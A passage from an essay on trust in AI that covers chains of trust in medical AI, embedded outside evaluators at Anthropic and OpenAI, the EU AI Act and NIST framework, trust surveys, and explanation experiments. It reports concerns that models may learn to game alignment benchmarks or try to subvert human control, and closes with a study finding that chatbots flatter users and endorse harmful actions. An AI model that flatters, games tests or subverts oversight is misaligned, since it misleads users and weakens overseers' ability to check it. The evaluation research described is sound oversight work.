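A defender of the proposal should probably say that the shared purpose belongs to the institution's rules and need not be anyone's motive. Von Eschenbach writes of "institutional or organizational norms and standards" that safeguard the people an institution serves. An insurer that cares only about money can still follow a rule that doctors must set the threshold based on medical evidence. This reading brings him close to Hawley's view that a trustee must meet its commitments, whatever its motives. The patient then needs evidence that the rule exists and that somebody checks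 compliance or punishes breaches, which a mission statement about fighting cancer won't provide.

The criminal courts are a harder case. A defendant wants to go home and a prosecutor may want him in prison, but they can still share a purpose if both accept that the hearing should reach a fair decision. But a defendant who thinks courts should punish people for what they did, not for what a statistical tool predicts they will do, rejects the purpose that COMPAS serves. Calling him a member of the system doesn't change this. Von Eschenbach offers no procedure for deciding whose view of the purpose should prevail.

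### Chains and webs

Trust doesn't automatically pass from one person to the next, even when everyone shares a purpose. Von Eschenbach calls it an open question how far trust can transfer and under what conditions.

One reason is that people trust each other with different tasks. The doctor may trust the technician to run the software quickly and keep the hospital out of court. The patient needs the technician to report any doubts about the scan, which could conflict with working quickly or avoiding lawsuits. So even if the patient fittingly trusts his doctor, and the doctor fittingly trusts the technician, the patient may not have good reason to trust the technician.

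Another reason is that risks accumulate. Suppose the patient's confidence depends on four links:

- the doctor acts on his behalf
- the technician reports accurately to her
- the explanation reflects what the network actually did
- the network works on patients like him.

If each link is sound with probability 0.9 and the links are independent, the probability that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

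For the whole chain to reach 0.9, each link would need a probability of about 0.974. These figures are only an illustration, and real links are rarely independent, because a careless hospital is likely to have both careless doctors and careless technicians. If failures tend to coincide, the true figure is higher than 0.66. But with four links at 0.9, it must lie between 0.6 and 0.9 however the failures are related, so the chain is never more secure than a single link. If a link is broken, the patient has weaker reasons for believing the diagnosis than he thinks, though the diagnosis may still be right.

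Durante's web suggests a good reply, since a web has more than one route to the same conclusion. Suppose a pathologist examines the patient's tissue under a microscope, without using the software. If this second route also has a 0.66 chance of being sound and is independent of the first, the chance that at least one is sound rises to about 0.88. The second route helps only if someone notices when the two disagree and finds out which is right.

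The second route also has to be independent of the first, because a pathologist who has already seen the software's result may simply agree with it. Webs of trust can even produce confidence without evidence. One hospital might buy the software because a hospital across town uses it, and that hospital might renew its contract because another buyer seems to have confirmed its choice, though neither has tested the software.

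### Experts who do not understand the model

The chain of trust in the cancer case ends with a technician who understands the explanations. But earlier in the article, von Eschenbach writes that deep learning may never be transparent to anyone, "not even to the expert". Because explanation methods are limited, the technician may have only a heatmap and have to guess why the software flagged the scan. The doctor would then be trusting someone who knows little more about the reason than she does.

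An expert can deserve trust without fully understanding an AI system. She can test what the model responds to and say honestly what she doesn't know. A technician who tells the doctor "nobody can explain this result, so do a biopsy before you operate" has given useful and trustworthy testimony. The patient needs experts to report accurately how far their knowledge goes, and they can do that even about a black box.

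This reply works best where there are accepted tests. A biopsy shows fairly soon whether the software was right about a tumour. Experts lack a comparable check on some of the gravest risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would work against human control or try to take over. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" companies is premature. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting standards, but companies don't yet make standardised claims about AI risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute.

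### Evaluators inside AI companies

Recent agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators closely resemble social vetting. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's reasoning is much like von Eschenbach's. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so experts will see the information and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

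EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. METR publishes its own results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

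In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

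Readers can see little of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

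A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The public is therefore roughly in the position of a patient who hears her doctor's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. That falls short of the insight von Eschenbach asked for. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate. Members of the public can't judge whether METR weighed the evidence well, so they have to decide whether METR is competent and honest enough for them to take its word.

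In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but said that the report did not adequately support it. It criticised the small sample in a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These criticisms are some evidence of METR's independence, because an evaluator that wanted mainly to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish either of them.

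Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who lived with or dated the people she audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

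The point about authority seems right, and it undermines the comparison with banks, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. But an evaluator can supply reliable information without the power to stop anything. Any pressure on METR's staff from the social ties, or from the company's ability to end the arrangement, is likely to push them towards leniency, which is a reason to give METR's favourable conclusions less weight than its unfavourable ones.

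OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ by organisation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December on whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

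Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The complete version goes to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the published report is favourable, the public will have some reason to believe that OpenAI tests its released models well. But the public will learn nothing directly about the internal-only models, which may be more capable, and will have to trust the committee to act on any bad results.

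Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that the team will examine whether models try to subvert human control, and that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an engineer privately admits that a safety test is broken, and Apollo can't confirm this, OpenAI can keep the admission out of the report by refusing to attest to it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI refused to attest to something and explain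 how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not how serious it was.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these arrangements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

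To make such assessments easier to judge, Apollo Research's earlier *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. Apollo is following this plan at OpenAI, where one of the claims it will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Testing specific claims partly answers Cotra, because a reader can understand what such a claim means and what would count against it, even if some of the evidence is secret. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies don't give their findings much weight.

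These evaluators check for dangers to the public at large. If the cancer patient's hospital built its diagnostic tool on one of these companies' models, he could not learn from a favourable report whether the tool works on patients like him or who chose the threshold for a biopsy. He would also need someone to vet the hospital.

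## Trustworthiness as a standard in AI policy and law

Patients can't vet a hospital or its software themselves, but a public authority might do it for them. Since 2019, the European Union, the United States and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have each made "trustworthy AI" an official aim, and the EU has passed a law to promote it.

The EU had an economic motive as well as a moral one. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the European Commission called lack of trust a main factor holding back wider use of the technology. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) describe the strategy that followed, in which regulators would signal that AI is trustworthy so that people would trust it and then use it more.

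### The expert group's guidelines

The Commission set up an expert group in June 2018. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the group's task was to draft ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. The group received more than 500 comments on its first draft and presented the final guidelines in April 2019.

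The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) define a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The guidelines leave lawfulness to existing law and deal mainly with the other two. They start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can understand and challenge what a system does. From these they derive seven requirements covering human control, safety and robustness, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness and diversity, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

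Each step is more practical than the last. For software that looks for cancer in hospital scans, the principle of preventing harm leads to the requirement of robustness, which leads to questions such as what staff will do when the software fails. In July 2020 the group published a checklist of such questions, which developers can use to assess their own systems without having to show anyone else the answers.

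In its glossary, the group adopts a definition of trust that includes beliefs about the trustee's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, although none of the seven requirements tests for benevolence. The group concedes that people don't usually ascribe trust to machines, and extends trust to everyone involved in a system's life cycle. This is close to von Eschenbach's proposal to trust the whole socio-technical system.

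### The NIST framework and the OECD principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under the framework, a trustworthy system has seven characteristics: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, since software that can't find tumours doesn't help a patient even if it protects his privacy. A hospital that followed the framework would assign responsibility for the software, work out who it might harm, test it, and deal with the most serious risks.

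The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Governments that sign up make a political commitment to promote the principles, but neither they nor companies take on a legal duty.

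NIST's framework is also voluntary, though laws can give NIST's work some force. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself partly by showing that it follows NIST's companion document on generative AI.

Americans also disagree about what belongs in the framework. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. Yet in December 2020 Trump had signed an order promoting "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies. Politicians can evidently agree that AI should be trustworthy while disagreeing about whether that includes, for instance, fairness.

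### From trustworthiness to risk classes

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. One purpose stated in its first article, which *Beyond Trustworthy AI* quotes, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The preamble repeats the expert group's seven requirements as principles, but a preamble creates no duties. The Act's duties depend on how risky a system is. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes risk as the basis on which the Act assigns "proxies of trustworthiness".

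Some practices are illegal, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. They include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A tool like COMPAS would normally be high-risk, but it would be illegal if it predicted crime solely from someone's profile or personality traits. Chatbots and deepfakes are mostly subject to disclosure duties, and general-purpose models have separate rules. Most other AI systems face few or no new duties.

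The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the system has passed a conformity assessment, the provider can put a CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. These duties cover much of the expert group's list. For high-risk systems, fairness is narrowed mainly to checking data for bias and, for some public bodies and companies, assessing effects on fundamental rights. Environmental well-being is left mostly to voluntary codes of conduct.

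A company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent.

Many of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the rules for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Portuguese law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. These bans take effect on 2 December 2026.

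### Transparency for one hospital tool

Suppose a hospital's software estimates a high probability of cancer from a patient's scan, and his doctor recommends a biopsy. The expert group, the Act and von Eschenbach would each call for an explanation, but they differ about who should explain what to whom.

The expert group recommended that people know when they are dealing with AI and what it can and can't do, and that they receive explanations suited to them. If the hospital followed this advice, the patient would learn that software had assessed his scan, that it sometimes mistakes scar tissue for tumours, and roughly why it had flagged him. But the guidelines are voluntary, so he would have no remedy if the hospital told him nothing.

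Under the Act's main transparency duty for high-risk systems, the provider must make the software transparent enough for the hospital's staff to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the software's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups. If the software does badly on patients over 80, a radiologist should be able to find that out. The provider can be fined for omitting this information, but the Act gives the patient no right to read the instructions.

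The Act gives people harmed by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only listed uses, which include emergency triage but not diagnostic devices. A patient given low priority by a triage system may therefore be able to demand an explanation under the Act. The patient with the suspicious scan cannot, though he may still get one under laws on informed consent or data protection.

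Von Eschenbach would ask whether the patient has some insight into the reasons for his result, or at least hears from an expert who does and whom he fittingly trusts. The Act could help, because a radiologist who has read the instructions can tell him how much weight to give the software. But the instructions mostly describe how the software performs across many patients. The provider must describe features that help explain a particular output only "where applicable", so the provider of a deep network with no such features could comply. The radiologist would then know how often the software is wrong without knowing why it flagged this patient.

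### No duty to act on the patient's behalf

The Act's rules on accuracy and robustness correspond fairly directly to von Eschenbach's requirement of competence. His requirement of insight has a partial counterpart in the Act, and his condition that a trustee act on the trustor's behalf has none.

Under the Act, the provider decides what a system is for, and the system has to perform well for that purpose. Suppose a provider sells hospitals a tool that ranks treatments partly by what they cost the hospital, and states this clearly in the instructions. The tool might meet every requirement for accuracy, oversight and documentation while putting the patient's interests second. The Act bans some kinds of manipulation and some ways of exploiting vulnerable people, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. These bans require much less of a provider than a duty to serve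 the patient's interests would.

EU law does impose a duty of this kind on investment firms, which must act in the best interests of their clients. Since August 2022, advisers and portfolio managers have also had to ask clients about their sustainability preferences. A broker who manages a client's money could therefore no longer defend buying coal shares on the grounds that the client had never mentioned the climate.

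There is a reasonable case for leaving such a duty out of the AI Act. The Act is largely a product-safety law, and a product affects many people whose interests conflict. A doctor who uses AI already has professional duties to her patient and can reject a recommendation that doesn't suit him. But this defence works only where someone has such duties and can reject the AI's recommendation. When a bank uses AI to assess a loan application, there may be nobody involved who has to act in the applicant's interests.

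In *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, Solaiman (2025) notes criticism that the Act neglects the relationships on which trust in healthcare depends. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo (2026) objects more generally that the EU treats trust as a property that engineers can design and regulators can evaluate. Drawing on African communitarian philosophy, he proposes that developers involve communities throughout a system's life and build trust with them gradually. For the scanning software, this might mean asking patients how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one more cancer. Their answers would give the provider some evidence of what patients value, which accuracy tests don't measure.

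### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt criticise the EU AI Act for conflating trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, which they analysed, a high-risk system earned the label "trustworthy" by passing a conformity assessment. The assessment required any remaining risks to be "acceptable", and in most cases the provider itself made that judgement. A system could therefore be called trustworthy largely because its provider found its risks acceptable.

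This is a problem because acceptability is partly a question of values. An engineer can calculate the benefits and harms of a lower threshold for biopsies, but she can't determine from her expertise alone whether the benefits justify the harms. Laux and colleagues call the Act's approach paternalistic because it leaves such judgements mainly to experts.

The public may also distinguish between uses of AI in ways that the Commission's proposal does not. In a Japanese experiment, people trusted a government chatbot less with questions about parental support than with questions about sorting waste, though neither use was high-risk under the proposal. None of the nine empirical studies examined closely in the review had participants from the EU, so the Commission had little evidence about which uses of AI in public services would worry Europeans.

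They also warn that companies can manipulate trust. In another Japanese study, more people trusted an AI-assisted nursing plan over one made without AI when told that a human was still involved in the decision. A company could give such an assurance even if the human hardly affected the outcome.

The final Act still requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider decides first, because it has to run the risk-management process. For medical devices that need an outside check, an independent certification body reviews the result. Laux and colleagues point out that providers choose these bodies and pay their fees, which gives the bodies a reason to be lenient if they want repeat business.

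Part of their critique is less convincing. They say the Act sharply divides trustworthy from untrustworthy AI before a system goes on sale, whereas trustworthiness has to be maintained over time. This is partly right, since a system either has a CE mark or doesn't. But providers must also manage risks throughout a system's life, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The final Act also lets anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, which gives the public a small part in the process.

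*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* is more favourable, arguing that certification gives the trustor an assurance, so that she does more than rely on the system. This seems right on Hawley's account of trust. A provider that marks its software as conforming to the Act has made a public commitment, and a hospital can fairly feel betrayed if the provider faked the tests. It doesn't follow that the provider is acting on the patient's behalf, because it never committed to that.

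### A label for anything good

Reinhardt's *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (2022) analysed roughly 100 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and research bodies. Together, the guidelines linked trustworthy AI to transparency, safety, privacy, human oversight, economic growth, environmental well-being and women's economic empowerment. No principle appeared in every document as a condition of trustworthiness. She concludes that "trustworthiness" is becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good, which researchers can't turn into a working concept.

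A long list of desirable qualities also tends to hide conflicts between them. If the hospital published every scan used to train its software, outsiders could check the scans for bias, but former patients would lose their privacy. Reinhardt found that guidelines rarely discuss such trade-offs. She adds that the guidelines treat trust as something the trustee can bring about alone, although the other person may refuse to trust or change her mind.

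Her criticism applies only partly to the official documents. The EU's and NIST's lists are broad but finite, and both bodies acknowledged that their requirements can conflict. The EU group wrote that developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But neither body gave a general method for making the trade-offs. If the scanning software is accurate, fair and secure but nobody can explain its results, the lists are not enough to determine whether it counts as trustworthy. With von Eschenbach's definition, people at least know to consider whether this patient has good reason to think the software and its users are serving him.

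### Ethics as delay, trust as a resource

Thomas Metzinger, one of the expert group's 52 members, attacked the guidelines as soon as they came out. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the text a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on its subject. He regarded the trustworthy AI story as a marketing narrative invented by industry. According to Times Higher Education, he later told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some passages for the guidelines, shared his disappointment.

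Metzinger's main complaint was that the guidelines contained no red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe would rule out altogether. The uses he wanted to rule out included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* also criticises the lack of red lines in the guidelines.

Later events support him only in part. The Commission proposed a binding law two years after the guidelines appeared, which is quick for the EU. If industry hoped that talk of ethics would prevent regulation, that hope failed. Social scoring is now illegal in many forms, but military AI is outside the Act's scope, and AI that nobody can understand is still legal. The rules for the hospital's software will take effect more than nine years after the guidelines. But the latest postponement resulted from a campaign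 to simplify EU rules and delays in writing technical standards, and had little to do with ethical debate.

In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) make a different complaint about industry's influence. They read more than 100 publications on AI, society and trust, and argue that many treat trust as a commodity. Machine learning needs data from people who use services, and people use services they trust. Policymakers and companies therefore begin to regard the public's trust as a raw material to be extracted, like the data. One report for the French government, for example, warned that widespread distrust could curb AI's development and the benefits it might bring. Writers who think of trust this way treat distrust as an obstacle to progress and stop asking whether the systems deserve trust.

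Krüger and Wilson admit that their sample was selective, so they show that this way of talking exists but not how common it is. The Commission's White Paper is a fairly clear example of it. Still, wanting trust for its benefits is not sinister. A hospital wants its patients' trust partly so that they will accept treatment, and that is fine as long as it also treats them well. The AI Act is less open to the objection than the White Paper because it places duties on those who make and use AI systems and does not require anyone to trust them.

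### Whether a loose word helps

Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, think that people have failed to agree on a definition of Trustworthy AI because they hold conflicting worldviews, of which the paper distinguishes four. Technocrats treat trust as a matter of measurement, while people with a relational view locate it in human relationships and a social contract. Critics contrast trust with power, and pragmatists look to everyday verification. To judge the scanning software, a technocrat would want its error rates, and someone with a relational view would look at how the doctor and patient use it together. A critic would ask who profits from it and who can refuse it, and a pragmatist would check some of its results against biopsies.

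Broniatowski and colleagues recommend a pluralistic approach that accepts the contradictions between these views instead of choosing one. They call trust a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that several groups can work on together while understanding it differently. A pluralistic approach is easy enough when the four groups only want different information, since the hospital can collect all of it. It is harder when one group thinks its own evidence is sufficient. For example, a regulator who approves the software on its error rates alone has in effect decided against the patient who wants to know whose interests the software serves.

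Much research takes a similarly narrow view. *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 publications on trust in healthcare AI, found that 66 of them left out the socio-technical system around the technology. It concludes that principles, metrics and checklists have a role in governance but are not sufficient signs of trustworthiness.

Defenders of the label "trustworthy AI" can reply that its vagueness is useful. Engineers, lawyers, companies and governments would never have agreed on a precise theory of trust, but they could all agree to pursue trustworthy AI, and lawmakers could then write exact rules. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues are wary of treating trust as a concept that unites disciplines, because quantitative measures of trust may not match the various things people mean by it.

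The AI Act partly supports the defenders' reply. The expert group recommended accuracy, and the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their systems are, with fines for breaking the rules. The vague requirement of accountability became specific duties to keep logs and documents, even though there was no agreement on what trust is.

But many of the Act's important terms are still vague, including "acceptable" risk and "sufficiently transparent". EU lawmakers largely left technical standards to define them, and the standards bodies did not finish in time for the original August 2026 deadline. Until they finish, a company and a regulator could both sincerely call the scanning software's risks acceptable and mean different things.

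The reply also assumes that the exact rules preserve what people originally agreed to. The expert group's definition of trust included benevolence, but the duties lawmakers later wrote for high-risk systems omit it. A patients' group that supported Trustworthy AI because it expected hospital software to put patients first would have helped pass a law that doesn't require this.

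## Why more trust is not always better

The European Commission hoped that people who trusted AI would use more of it. That plan conflates how much people say they trust AI, how much they rely on it, and how much it deserves either. These can easily differ, as when a busy doctor thinks poorly of her software but relies on it because she has no time to check it. O'Neill's well-placed trust depends on how good the software is, which neither the doctor's opinion nor her habits show.

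### What people say and what they do

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent international survey. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each. They work at the University of Melbourne and had funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG.

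Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four topics (AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare, or AI for hiring and promotion) and asked "How willing are you to trust" it. Across all four topics, 46 percent were at least somewhat willing, 35 percent were unwilling and 19 percent were neither. Willingness was highest for AI in healthcare, at 52 percent, and lowest for AI in hiring and promotion, at 42 percent.

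In the same survey, 66 percent of people said they deliberately used AI on a regular basis, but the researchers counted anyone who used it every few months as a regular user. Only 38 percent used it at least once a week, fewer than the 46 percent who were willing to trust it. These figures therefore do not show that many people use AI frequently without trusting it.

Changes over time are better evidence that trust in AI and use of it can change independently. The team had asked people in 17 of these countries some of the same questions in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

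| Share of respondents in the 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Employees whose organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

Von Eschenbach noticed this pattern of rising use and falling trust in older Edelman surveys. Edelman's figures have continued in the same direction. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports a three-point fall in trust in technology companies going into 2026.

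At any given time, however, people who trust AI more also tend to use it more (the correlation is 0.48). In emerging economies, 57 percent are willing to trust AI and 80 percent use it regularly, compared with 39 and 58 percent in advanced economies. Both patterns can hold at once, because nearly everyone can start using AI more while the people who trust it still use it more than others do. Some employees probably feel they have little choice about using AI, since almost half worry about being left behind if they don't use it at work.

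The survey doesn't measure trust in von Eschenbach's sense. Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects good things of it, and they measure it by asking whether people would rely on the system's output or share information with it. Von Eschenbach would call much of this reliance rather than trust. Another set of questions comes closer to his two conditions. People seem to doubt AI's competence less than its safety and ethics, since 65 percent thought AI systems could give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52 percent thought them safe, secure and ethically sound.

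These figures also don't show whether AI deserved more trust in 2022 or in 2024. Trust fell even though the best systems became much more capable in those two years. The researchers suggest that people who used AI more also learned more about its limits. If so, some of the lost trust was misplaced. But different people answered the two surveys, so the results can't show whether the new users were the ones who lost trust.

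Surveys with different questions show different trends. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites Ipsos polling in 30 countries. In many of them, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, including by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. According to Gallup (2026), 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI is not one thing and varies with the system, the person and the context.

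Trust in AI can rise because people have lost faith in something else. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, cite a study of content moderation by Molina and Sundar in which people who distrusted other humans sometimes trusted AI more. If trust in a government's welfare software rises, the government may have improved the software, or it may only have given people a lower opinion of its officials.

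### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Experiments can show whether people trust an AI's answers more when they are right, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test. The participants received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and in some conditions the AI also explained its advice. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

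*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people relied more on a language model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

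These results are awkward for anyone who recommends explanations as a way to build trust, but less so for von Eschenbach, who wants explanations to give the trustor insight. A patient may gain no insight from a fluent explanation of why a mole looks harmless if she can't check any of it. Sources and contradictions helped because they gave people something to check.

### One hundred cases

How much people trust an AI matters less than when they trust it, as an invented example shows. Suppose three doctors use an AI that gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. When a doctor sets the AI's answer aside and judges the case alone, the doctor is right half the time and may still reach the same answer as the AI.

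Dr Adams accepts every answer the AI gives. Dr Brown can sometimes tell when the AI is wrong, so she accepts 78 answers, of which 72 are right and only 6 are wrong. Dr Clark also accepts 78 answers, but he picks them at random.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Cases judged alone | Errors in those cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
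| Brown | 72 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 17 |
| Clark (on average) | 62.4 | 15.6 | 22 | 11 | 26.6 |

Brown and Clark trust the AI equally often, and would probably give the same answer to a survey. Yet Clark makes about ten more errors. In general, a doctor who accepts *a* answers, of which *w* are wrong, makes

*w* + (100 − *a*)/2

errors on average. With *a* fixed at 78, the total can be anything from 11, if she accepts no wrong answers, to 31, if she accepts all 20 of them.

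Suppose the hospital adds persuasive explanations, and all three doctors start accepting everything. Average trust goes up. Clark's errors fall from about 27 to 20, but Brown's rise from 17 to 20. The hospital could not tell from the rise in trust which doctors had improved and which had got worse.

For someone like Clark, who can't tell good answers from bad, more trust is better in this example. If he accepts *a* answers at random, he makes 0.2*a* + 0.5(100 − *a*) = 50 − 0.3*a* errors, so he makes three fewer errors for every ten extra answers he accepts. This holds only because the AI is right more often than he is. If it were right in just 40 cases, he would make 50 + 0.1*a* errors and would do best to ignore it. Whether a campaign to raise trust helps or harms users like Clark therefore depends on whether the AI is more accurate than they are.

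### Flattering chatbots

The three doctors had only accuracy to worry about. A system can also win trust by seeming to be on someone's side.

Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, participants dealt with either a flattering model or one that was readier to disagree. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who dealt with the flattering model were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and preferred it.

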